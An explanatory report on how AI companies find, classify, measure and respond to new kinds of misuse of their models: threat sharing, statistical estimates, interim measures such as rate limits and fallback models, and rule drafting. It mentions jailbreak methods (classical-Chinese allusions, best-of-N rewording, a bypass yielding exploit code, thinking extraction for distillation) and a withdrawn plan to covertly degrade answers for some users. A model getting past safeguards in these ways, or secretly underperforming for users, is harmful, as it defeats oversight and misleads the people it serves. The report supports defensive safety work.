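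In November, a US government task force discussed encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks against them, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). These organizations would see damage that an AI company can't, but a report would help the company only if it included details that investigators could match to an account.

### What holds sharing back

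The Frontier Model Forum says companies hesitate to share information because doing so could expose them to regulatory penalties, help a competitor, or create legal liability. A company that reports a jailbreak also reveals that its own safeguards failed. The Forum therefore wants voluntary sharing kept separate from mandatory reporting, so that warning another company doesn't trigger a legal obligation. The concern is reasonable, because a company that expects an investigation after every warning will probably send fewer of them, but the Forum's members would also benefit from lighter obligations.

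Competition law also complicates sharing, because the companies best placed to warn each other are rivals. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control rules allow, and on when information given voluntarily to an agency could become public. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some legal protection when they share information about cyber threats, but it was close to expiring in November 2026. Business groups asked Congress to renew it for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Even if renewed, the law would offer little protection to a company sharing an unusual biology question, because it covers cyber threats.

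The most useful information is also the hardest to share without violating someone's privacy. In the Indonesian romance scam described earlier, the scammers' daily reports identified each victim. A bank could use those names to stop payments, but sharing them would disclose the victims' private details without their consent. OpenAI blacked out parts of the report it published. Companies can share a jailbreak with far less risk because the prompt usually works without any information about its author.

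The Forum warns that reports without context or priorities can overwhelm the recipient with irrelevant information. One conversation with an explanation of why it is harmful may be more useful than a list of 1,000 suspicious phone numbers, especially when the recipient has no name for the harm.

### Whether sharing has helped

The Frontier Model Forum says the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at its members, but it doesn't list the improvements or give figures. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know how many shared jailbreaks still worked on the recipients' models, how many the recipients had already found, and how quickly they blocked the rest.

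Individual cases offer better evidence because they show that outside information can lead to action against real operations. The lead from WhatsApp started an investigation that ended in bans. In 2025, OpenAI and Meta each shared information that contributed to further investigation and enforcement, according to OpenAI. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI would soon have found these accounts by itself, and companies have little reason to publish tips that didn't lead to action.

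Reports shared between companies show how operations respond to bans. After WhatsApp banned groups linked to one scam, the scammers used ChatGPT to write messages blaming the bans on false reports from a competitor. The scam continued, but OpenAI could see how the scammers reacted. Sharing what it saw could help WhatsApp recognize the replacement groups.

Some operations can continue where no AI company can monitor or stop them. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without it. The wider effort also used models running on the operators' own computers. The social media platforms that carried the posts could still act on a warning.

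## Deciding whether a lead is a new category

To decide whether a suspicious cluster, a banned account or a tip points to a new category of misuse, reviewers can ask five questions in order:

1. Is the harm real?
2. Does an existing category already cover it?
3. Does it need a different response?
4. How common is it?
5. How severe could one case be?

This order saves work because reading 30 conversations takes an hour or two, while a good estimate of prevalence can take weeks. But if a lead could plausibly end in mass deaths, reviewers should consider its severity immediately.

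OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, describes a shorter sequence for safety incidents. Staff decide whether an event qualifies as an incident, rate its severity and notify the right teams. The framework doesn't give the criteria they use.

### Confirming the harm

Reviewers should read the conversations themselves. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the model writing Clio's summaries may misinterpret slang or miss sarcasm and recent news.

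They also need to check what the model answered, since it may still refuse a request that gets past a classifier. For the classical Chinese jailbreak, Sangfor's staff counted an attempt as successful if the model decoded the allusions and gave a substantive answer. A refused request still shows what someone wants, but it is usually less urgent.

Once Sangfor's staff confirm a threat, they write a short report on it. Ming and colleagues reproduce two of these reports. Each describes the threat, the forms it takes and where its boundary lies, and comes with at least 30 examples. One, on gambling, lists four forms: teaching betting systems, calculating odds and stakes, helping people cheat, and presenting gambling as a way to earn a living. Staff take about two hours to confirm a threat and prepare this material.

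### Whether an existing category covers it

A guardrail can miss a harm that already falls under a category in the taxonomy. Sangfor's category for endangering national security explicitly includes violations of territorial sovereignty, yet the guardrail missed most false territorial claims. Ming and colleagues treat each new harm as an uncovered scenario within one of the ten existing categories.

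A quick test is to run the current classifier on examples of the suspected misuse. Reviewers should find these examples by searching stored traffic for the topic, including conversations the classifier blocked. If they use only complaints about missed requests, the classifier will fail on nearly all of the examples, even if it catches most other cases. If the classifier catches 27 of 30 harmful conversations found through the search, the company may not need a new category.

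An existing rule about behavior can also cover a case that no content category fits. Anthropic had no rule against writing search keywords, but it had one against coordinated abuse, so it could remove the spam network that Clio found. The sexually explicit role-play network broke a content rule as well. According to Tamkin and colleagues, Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of that rule, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated.

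### When a separate category is worth having

A separate category is useful mainly if it changes how people investigate or respond to the misuse. The new misuse may call for a different penalty, a specialist reviewer, or evidence from a whole account instead of one message.

OpenAI made this kind of decision about model capabilities in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the capabilities it monitors because they could lead to severe harm. An earlier version had a single category for model autonomy. OpenAI split it into three capabilities: improving AI systems, carrying out long tasks without direction, and surviving and acquiring resources independently. It gave the first its own category because the risk was distinct and OpenAI measured it with different tests. It put the other two on a list for further research.

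Splitting misuse into too many categories leaves too few examples in each. Suppose a company has 300 harmful test conversations and its classifier catches 270 of them. The 95% confidence interval for recall is about 86% to 93%. If the company splits those conversations evenly among ten categories and the classifier catches 27 of the 30 in one category, the interval for that category is about 73% to 98%, which is too wide to tell a mediocre detector from an excellent one. False alarms can also add up. Ten detectors that each wrongly flag 0.1% of a million daily conversations could produce up to 10,000 false alarms a day, compared with 1,000 for one detector.

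Stretching an old category too far hides failures. Suppose a fraud classifier catches 95% of 9,800 familiar cases but only 10% of 200 cases of a new scam. Its overall recall is still 93.3%, so the company may not notice that the classifier misses 180 of the 200 new cases. Reviewers may also look for the wrong evidence. If they treated the dating-app network as an ordinary romance scam, they might keep searching for an incriminating message when the evidence lay in how the studio ran its apps.

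A subcategory is probably the best default. The company keeps the old heading but gives the new misuse its own examples and test set, much as Sangfor does. It can create a separate category later if the misuse needs a different response.

### Labeling the first examples

Reviewers have to agree on what qualifies as a case before they can count cases. Thirty examples from the same account mostly show one person's habits, so reviewers should draw examples from several accounts, dates and languages. They also need harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones. For gambling, Sangfor's harmless examples include a question about how banks can detect illegal flows of money.

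Two reviewers should label the same conversations separately before they discuss them. When most conversations are harmless, the share of matching labels can hide disagreement about which ones are harmful. Suppose each reviewer marks 10 of 100 conversations as harmful, but they have only 5 in common. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither marked, so their agreement is 90%, but they agree on only a third of the 15 conversations that at least one of them marked.

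Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two reviewers who each marked 10% at random would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of the conversations. Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

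Each reviewer should record their original label, the reason for it and the evidence they saw. Two reviewers may disagree only because one read a single message and the other read the whole account. The original labels are worth keeping after the reviewers settle a case, because disagreements can later reveal unclear wording in the rule.

### Estimating prevalence from a random sample

Reviewers can't estimate how common the misuse is from these first examples, because they went looking for them. An estimate requires a random sample of traffic, which will often contain no cases if the misuse is rare.

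Finding none still sets an upper limit. If a share *p* of all conversations belongs to the category, the chance that *n* random conversations include no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If reviewers find no cases in *n* random conversations, the 95% upper bound on the true share is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. Finding none in 3,000 conversations gives a bound of 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 cases a day among a million daily conversations. To lower the bound to 10 cases a day, reviewers would have to read 300,000 conversations without finding one, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute each.

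The rule also assumes that reviewers recognize every case they read. If they recognize only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. For misuse like the dating-app network, where single messages look harmless, a company should sample accounts or operators instead.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged traffic separately

Reviewers can learn more from the same amount of reading if they divide the traffic into parts that probably contain different shares of misuse, then sample each part at random. This is called stratified sampling. The estimated total is the sum over all parts:

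estimated cases = Σₕ *N*ₕ (*x*ₕ / *n*ₕ)

*N*ₕ is the number of conversations in part *h*, *n*ₕ is the number reviewed and *x*ₕ is the number of hits. The table gives a worked example for a day with a million conversations, 1% of them flagged by a novelty score.

| Part of traffic | Conversations | Reviewed | Hits | Estimated cases | Range allowed by the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 200 | 20 | 1,000 | About 600–1,500 |
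| Unflagged | 990,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0–2,970 |

The best estimate is 1,000 cases, but the total could be as high as about 4,500. Most of that uncertainty comes from the unflagged traffic, even though reviewers read five times as many conversations there and found no cases. This is because each unflagged conversation they read represents 990 others, compared with 50 for each flagged one. Finding one case in the unflagged sample would have almost doubled the estimate.

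The result is also weak evidence of how well the novelty score works. The score may have flagged every case or only about a quarter of them.

If reviewers have time for another 1,000 conversations, they should probably read unflagged ones. Finding no hits in a total of 2,000 unflagged conversations would lower the upper limit for that group from 2,970 to 1,485. Reading 1,000 more flagged conversations would lower the upper limit for the flagged group by only about 300.

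Stratifying is still much better than sampling all traffic together. If there were 1,000 cases in total, a simple random sample of 1,200 conversations would contain about one. A company could also have a language model read the unflagged traffic and flag anything suspicious. That might find some of the hidden cases, but the company would still have to randomly sample whatever the model didn't flag, and the rule of three would apply to that sample too.

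### Estimating how much misuse is still unseen

Besides counting cases of a category its reviewers can describe, a company may want to know how much of its misuse belongs to categories that have not yet appeared in its samples. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this kind of quantity while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species their traps have missed.

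The Good–Turing estimate of the share in unseen categories is:

*P*₀ ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

*N* is the number of cases in a random sample, and *n*₁ is the number of categories that appear exactly once. Suppose reviewers examine 400 harmful conversations and find 180 cases of fraud, 120 of malware, 70 of sexual content and 24 involving weapons. The other 6 are each the only case in their category. The estimated share of harmful conversations in categories absent from the sample is *n*₁/*N* = 6/400, or 1.5%. If the company receives 2,000 harmful conversations a day, about 30 would belong to such categories.

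We can see why this works by setting aside one of the 400 conversations at random. The chance that its category doesn't appear among the other 399 is 6/400, because only six categories have a single case. The next conversation should be about as likely to belong to a category missing from the sample.

The estimate doesn't show whether those 30 conversations belong to one category or thirty. Some may belong to categories already in the company's taxonomy that didn't appear in the sample. The estimate also depends on how finely reviewers divide the categories. If they split fraud into dozens of types, more types will appear exactly once and the estimate will rise, even though the traffic hasn't changed.

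Good–Turing assumes that cases are independent draws from a mix that stays the same. The mix changes when people switch methods after a ban, so later misuse no longer resembles the sample. The cases also aren't independent, because one operator can produce thousands of similar conversations in a day. A category may therefore appear many times or not at all, and rarely exactly once. Finally, some misuse is disguised well enough to stay out of the sample of harmful conversations.

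For these reasons, the estimate will often be too low. An estimate of zero is especially suspect, because it means only that no category appeared exactly once. Counting operators instead of conversations would reduce the effect of bursts, but only where investigators have already linked each operator's accounts.

### Published criteria for severity

The published criteria mostly concern which risks a company should prepare for, but reviewers can adapt them to individual leads. OpenAI gives a capability its closest monitoring if the risk meets five criteria:

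- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can track the capability.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** people could not cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is immediate, or nothing feasible could prevent it once it is under way.

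Capabilities that don't meet all five criteria can go onto OpenAI's research list, where staff develop better tests and descriptions of the threat. A similar list would suit leads that look serious but have too little evidence.

What qualifies depends heavily on the severity threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a much lower one, under which severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Both thresholds would exclude the dating-app network, although OpenAI says its other safeguards cover less severe harms.

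The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits signatories that develop the most capable general-purpose models to estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk. They can express these estimates in words, such as "unlikely" and "high", or as numerical ranges for the probability and the damage in euros. When looking for risks, they also have to consider incidents, near misses and what they learn from monitoring released models, so a lead from live traffic can add a risk to the list.

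The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents also depend on the type of harm. A company has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. These deadlines do not depend on how often such incidents happen.

Anthropic considers more factors, which Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic's New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today's Models* lists as likelihood, scale, the people affected, duration, causality, how much the technology contributes and whether mitigation is feasible. Reviewers could use the list to catch something they had overlooked, but they can't tell from the list alone which of two leads should come first.

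MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reported incidents on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 13 types of harm. It rates each incident separately, so it does not capture harm that builds up across many of them. Reviewers could also miss this kind of harm if they rated one flirtatious message from a dating-app persona instead of the whole operation.

### Ranking by frequency or by worst case

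Suppose reviewers have two leads, a job scam that appears in 1,000 conversations a day and a weapons request that appears once a month. This table uses invented figures to show how the ranking works.

| | Job scam | Weapons request |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1,000 a day | 1 a month |
| Chance that a conversation leads to harm | 1 in 100 | Between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000 |
| Damage if it does | $2,000 | $100 billion |
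| Expected damage per day | $20,000 | About $330 to $330,000 |

The scam ranks first by frequency, and the weapons request ranks first by worst case. Expected damage combines the two measures but doesn't give a clear ranking here, because it depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well. Depending on that probability, the weapons request could be 60 times less important than the scam or 17 times more important.

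Reviewers can at least show that uncertainty. In a survey by MIT FutureTech, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each of 24 AI risks, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Doing the same for a lead would show whether reviewers think it is moderately harmful or almost certainly harmless with a small chance of catastrophe, a difference that could be lost in a single score.

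A company should probably keep two lists. The first would hold any lead with a plausible path to mass casualties, and someone would investigate each of these even if there were only one case. The second could rank all other leads by expected damage, using the prevalence estimates. Google DeepMind's (2025) safety framework similarly reserves the strictest measures for the most critical threats.

The first list is useful only if it stays short. With enough imagination, reviewers could connect almost any lead to a catastrophe, so they should have to describe how the harm would happen and what the model would add.

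Strict criteria can also exclude too much. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025 because the risks did not fit its criteria. Zvi Mowshowitz found this argument unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. OpenAI's earlier framework had described a critical level of persuasion at which a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief.

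OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now includes a related category, harmful manipulation, which covers influence operations and election interference. OpenAI is still working out how to assess these risks and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand. It will therefore depend heavily on reviewers to recognize new misuse of this kind in live traffic.

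## Acting before a rule or detector exists

Even after reviewers recognize a new category, a company may need weeks to write a rule and train a detector. It can limit the damage in the meantime, but it will be acting on partial evidence, and some of the people it acts against will be innocent.

### Matching the measure to the evidence

The table lists eight interim measures. The middle column suggests a sensible standard of evidence and does not describe any company's policy.

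| Measure | Evidence it requires | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Watch only | A plausible lead and no sign of imminent harm | Victims, if the misuse continues |
| Limit the rate of requests | Harm that depends on volume | Legitimate heavy users |
| Ask for verification | Risk that depends on who the user is | People who can't prove who they are |
| Send requests to a weaker model | Harm that depends on the stronger model's ability | Specialists, who get worse answers |
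| Restrict a feature | Misuse that relies on the feature | Developers who built on it |
| Ban accounts | A violation tied to those accounts | Users who lose access |
| Warn others | Details the recipient can check | Anyone wrongly named |
| Delay a release | Doubt that the safeguards are ready | Everyone waiting for the product |

A measure that is easy to reverse needs less evidence. Let *p* be the probability that an account is misusing the system, *h* the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and *c* the cost to the user if it isn't. Acting does more good than harm on average when *ph* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or:

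*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

Suppose stopping a scammer prevents $2,000 in losses, and *p* is the probability that an account belongs to a scammer. If a one-day suspension costs an innocent user $100, the company should suspend the account once *p* passes about 5%. If a permanent ban costs an innocent user $10,000, the company should wait to ban the account until *p* reaches about 83%.

The lower threshold is uncomfortable because at 5% the company would suspend 19 innocent users for every scammer. The formula counts a dollar lost by an innocent user the same as a dollar saved for a victim, and many people would reject that. A company may also set its threshold too high, since it loses revenue when it suspends a customer but rarely pays for a scam victim's losses.

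### Watching and slowing an account

Watching an account lets investigators find others linked to it before a ban alerts the operator. But harm can happen faster than reviewers work. Anthropic describes data thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. In one, the attacker went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, the attacker used one stolen token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A team that checked the account once a day would probably have been too late to stop either.

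Monitoring is safer after a ban, when it is meant to catch an operator who returns. Anthropic added this kind of monitoring after banning a Chinese-speaking espionage group that had targeted about 50 organizations.

Rate limits help when misuse needs many attempts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone rewords the same prompt hundreds of times until one version bypasses the safeguards. A limit of 20 requests an hour would stretch 300 attempts over 15 hours. It would do much less against an operator with many accounts. If the dating-app studio had spread its 170,000 daily messages evenly over 1,000 accounts, each would have sent 170 a day.

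### Sending requests to a weaker model

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the first of its Mythos models to only a handful of organizations because it believed no existing safeguards were sufficient for wider use. Less than three months later, it released a public version, Claude Fable 5, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch.

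A company can block a whole topic before it has a precise detector, because the classifier only has to recognize the topic. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. After launch, the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. By August 7, biology requests in its tests went to a weaker model about 85% less often, though requests for professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went there.

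Blocking requests that are probably harmless also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic calls these requests a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier may get answers only to requests in this margin, not to dangerous ones.

Switching to an older model helps only when the harm depends on what the stronger model can do. An older model could compare staking plans for sic bo or play a dating-app persona about as well as the stronger one. The new harm also has to fall within a topic that the classifier already recognizes.

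### Restricting a feature or checking who users are

A company can block a method of misuse without identifying everyone who uses it. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, often involves thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a technique that extracted Claude's thinking by editing earlier parts of a conversation while preserving the record of that thinking. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it blocked such edits for new API accounts. Existing accounts could still make them for the time being, which gave honest developers time to adapt but left the technique available to distillers who already had accounts.

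Verifying users' identities is harder to improvise. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

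The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic has an interest in that finding, but if the finding is right, making Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days prevented little harm.

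During the suspension, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a shared standard for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one already causing devastating damage to power grids, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. The technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first criterion, so it would probably not justify a general suspension under this standard.

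### Delaying a release

Most interim measures require some evidence of misuse, but a company can delay a release because it lacks evidence that the model is safe. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic later paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). His statement gives a condition for ending the pause but no date.

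Johnson presents the six-week delay in the headline as a delay to a model's release, but Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that it applies to training. Amodei said the training delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve security and alignment and was not a response to a specific incident. Only the release pause is a direct response to weak misuse classifiers.

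The pause also shows a limit of switching to a weaker model, which depends on a classifier to decide when to switch. In June, Anthropic could make up for an imprecise biology classifier by making it very broad. If even a broad classifier misses too many harmful requests, the company has to improve it or hold back the model.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk of misuse depends on what safeguards developers build and how they test them. Delaying a model's release gives them time for both, but it does nothing about misuse of models already on the market. It also deprives developers of live traffic, where they would find misuse that their testers had not imagined.

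### Banning accounts under another rule

When no rule covers a new harm, the operator has often broken a different rule. Companies have removed accounts for fraudulent registration, coordinated abuse or use from an unsupported region. Anthropic could have banned most of the dating-app studio's accounts for reselling access from China without proving that any user had been deceived. It has also banned accounts in some biology cases under regional rules.

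Banning accounts for a false payment identity or a proxy connection is faster because investigators can confirm either one long before they understand a scam. Early bans may also stop an operation before it reaches many people. Anthropic removed the operator of 70 fake news sites before the network had a real audience, although it had already published at least 8,913 articles. But most of the influence operations in Anthropic's report attracted little genuine interest, so this one might not have found an audience anyway.

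Banning accounts under an existing rule may leave the new harm out of the company's records. Suppose the company bans 1,000 accounts for using the service from an unsupported region, and 40 of them were running a new kind of scam. If staff record only the rule they enforced, the statistics will show 1,000 regional violations and no scams. The company will also have no labeled examples of the scam for training a detector, and the same scam may continue from supported countries. Staff could avoid much of this by recording the suspected harm separately from the rule.

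Users can also be misled about why a company is acting. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted a passage from Fable 5's system card, the document that describes its tests and safeguards. Anthropic planned to make the model less effective at helping develop advanced language models, without telling the affected users, through methods such as altering their prompts or adjusting the model itself. It partly justified this by citing its existing ban on using Claude to build competing models. It expected the change to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

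After an outcry, Anthropic said that Fable 5 would visibly switch to Opus 4.8 for these requests and that API users would get a reason for each refusal. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also cited national security, a different concern from competition. Anthropic apologized and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026).

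A hidden safeguard is harder for an attacker to test. But a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is incapable or the company has weakened it, so they don't know whether there is anything to appeal. The company also won't hear about false alarms from people who don't know they were affected.

### Objections to acting early

The argument against acting early is that it can harm innocent people. A banned developer may lose access to a working product, and a blocked biologist may have to use a less capable model. Even people who welcomed Fable 5 thought its safeguards went too far. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune (2026).

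Human review before a ban can catch some mistakes, especially when an account's history explains a suspicious message. Human review is too slow for every request, so automatic measures should be easy to reverse. A company could immediately send a doubtful request to a weaker model and ban the account only after a person has read the evidence.

Appeals can correct mistakes that reviewers miss, but only if users know what happened and why. Stolen access keys complicate this because the account holder is a victim, not the attacker. One key stolen by the ShinyHunters affiliates was used to attack other organizations for about three weeks. Banning the account would have punished its owner, but disabling the key and warning the owner could have stopped the attacker with less disruption.

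Interim measures tend to outlast the emergency that prompted them. If no harm occurs while a restriction is in force, the company can't easily tell whether the restriction worked or was unnecessary. An expiry date would force staff to justify the restriction with new evidence or lift it. But attackers could wait for a published date, so a restriction on potentially catastrophic misuse should probably end only after a review.

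### What zero data retention protects and removes

Reviewing a case properly usually means letting staff read private conversations. Many businesses avoid this through zero data retention agreements, under which the AI company does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists health data, financial records and proprietary research among the material these agreements protect. The agreements also exclude customers' content from the logs that OpenAI uses to monitor abuse. Existing automated checks still run, but they examine each interaction separately.

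An investigator who learns of a new scam therefore can't search last month's traffic for it, compare accounts or label past examples. Even a perfect rule written the next day would apply only to future conversations.

Anthropic responded in June 2026 by requiring that conversations with Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, be retained for 30 days. By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags one, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

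Keeping conversations for 30 days may not be enough when discovery is slow. In the earlier example, a novelty score caught one of the ten misuse conversations that occurred each day, so a cluster took 30 days to reach the 30 cases needed for review. If reviewers then spent two weeks confirming the harm, the company would have deleted 126 of the conversations the score missed.

Even 30 days of data retention was too long for some customers, such as banks, law firms and drug companies, which often have strict rules about who may see their records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems search it for patterns across sessions and accounts, then send any alerts to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets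 your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers must find staff to review those alerts. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention, so Anthropic has temporarily given up some of the evidence it had said it needed.

OpenAI is testing a similar system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert but not the content, and customers can choose to share more to appeal or help an investigation.

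Both systems should work well for stolen keys, because the customer is a victim and has a strong reason to investigate. They are less reliable when the customer is responsible for the misuse. For example, a system that alerted only the customer would have sent the dating-app studio the warnings about its own scam.

An automated system may have no alert for a new category of misuse because nobody has defined the harm yet. The AI company's staff can't read the conversations to find what the system missed, so they depend on customers to volunteer examples.

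## Drafting and testing the new rule

A company can block a whole topic or ban accounts under an old rule without defining the new harm precisely, but a lasting rule needs a definition that different people will apply in the same way. Drafters usually write a definition, have people and a model apply it separately to a small set of cases, examine the disagreements, then revise the wording and repeat the process.

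### The drafting loop

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) set out an early version of this loop. Policy experts wrote a guideline and labeled a small "golden set" of examples. GPT-4 then read the guideline and labeled the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differed, the experts asked GPT-4 for its reasoning, looked for unclear definitions and revised the text. They repeated the GPT-4 labeling and the revision until they were satisfied with the guideline, and could then use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller classifier.

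OpenAI wrote that this reduced the cycle from months to hours, though it gave no timed example. The saving applies to writing, labeling and feedback. A company still has to notice the harm and decide what to prohibit.

GPT-4's labels were about as good as those of lightly trained moderators, according to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*. Well-trained moderators did better in every area tested, though often by a small margin. So when GPT-4's label differs from the expert's, that is a reason to reread the rule, but the expert may well be right.

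The choice of test cases matters as much as the choice of model, because easy cases reveal little about the rule's wording. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labeled Bluesky posts. In a random sample, they disagreed on 31 posts. They settled 21 of these through discussion, which also improved the guidelines, and a third annotator decided the other 10. Among posts that moderators had acted on, the two disagreed 163 times. They agreed on every post in a group chosen as safe, so a test set of such posts would have suggested that the guidelines were already clear.

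### Unclear rules and labeling mistakes

Rewriting the rule is the wrong response to some disagreements among raters. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people who were asked to judge only the chatbot's responses.

| Cause | Example from the ratings | Remedy |
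|---|---|---|
| Labeling mistake | Some people marked a safe response as unsafe because the user's message was harmful | Explain the task again and correct the labels |
| Unclear rule | Some people thought a chatbot should refuse a harmful message, while the official label accepted a change of subject | State which responses are acceptable |
| Different values | College-educated raters marked advice to drink tea for a cough as unsafe, and less-educated raters marked it as safe | Decide how to weigh the different views |

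When reviewers disagree on a label, drafters can find out why by asking each one which message they judged and which sentence of the rule they applied. If one reviewer judged the wrong message, that reviewer's label is a mistake and the rule can stay as it is. If both can defend their answers from the same sentence, that sentence needs rewording. If they agree on what the sentence means but one of them dislikes the result, rewording it won't settle the disagreement.

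Oesterling and colleagues warn that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. They instead fit a simple model to each person's labels to show which features predict an "unsafe" verdict. This needs many labels per person, so it will probably be more useful after launch than for the first 30 cases.

Disagreement with a model should be interpreted with the same care. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeats the labeling from 14 political science studies and finds that human coders were often divided on the cases where a model disagreed with them. It recommends using disagreement among several models as an inexpensive way to flag ambiguous texts or rules. Models often disagree. When Oesterling and colleagues compared five models as annotators on a set about drugs and weapons, each pair gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the samples.

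Drafters can also measure whether a revision has made a rule clearer. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask a group of raters whether a rule permits each of several cases. If *x̄* is the average judgment that the rule permits a case, from 0 to 1, the disagreement on that case is:

*d* = 4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*)

*d* is 0 when all raters agree and 1 when they split evenly. If nine of ten raters think the rule permits the case, *d* is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.36. The rule's score is the average *d* over all cases. Drafters can compare two versions of the rule only if they test both on the same cases with comparable raters.

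The method also checks whether the rule *prohibits* each case, because a rule may neither permit nor prohibit it. Dong and colleagues describe a ban on using AI for homework and a student who uses AI to quiz herself. The ban does not prohibit this, but it does not clearly permit it either. The final judgment is the average of the results from both checks.

Simulated raters can make this cheaper, with some loss of accuracy. On 20 policies about campus speech, scores from simulated raters had a rank correlation of 0.48 with scores from real people. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much less well. On policies that the researchers designed to expose this weakness, the direct ratings ranked them in nearly reverse order. A drafter should therefore have a model apply the rule to cases instead of asking it whether the rule is clear.

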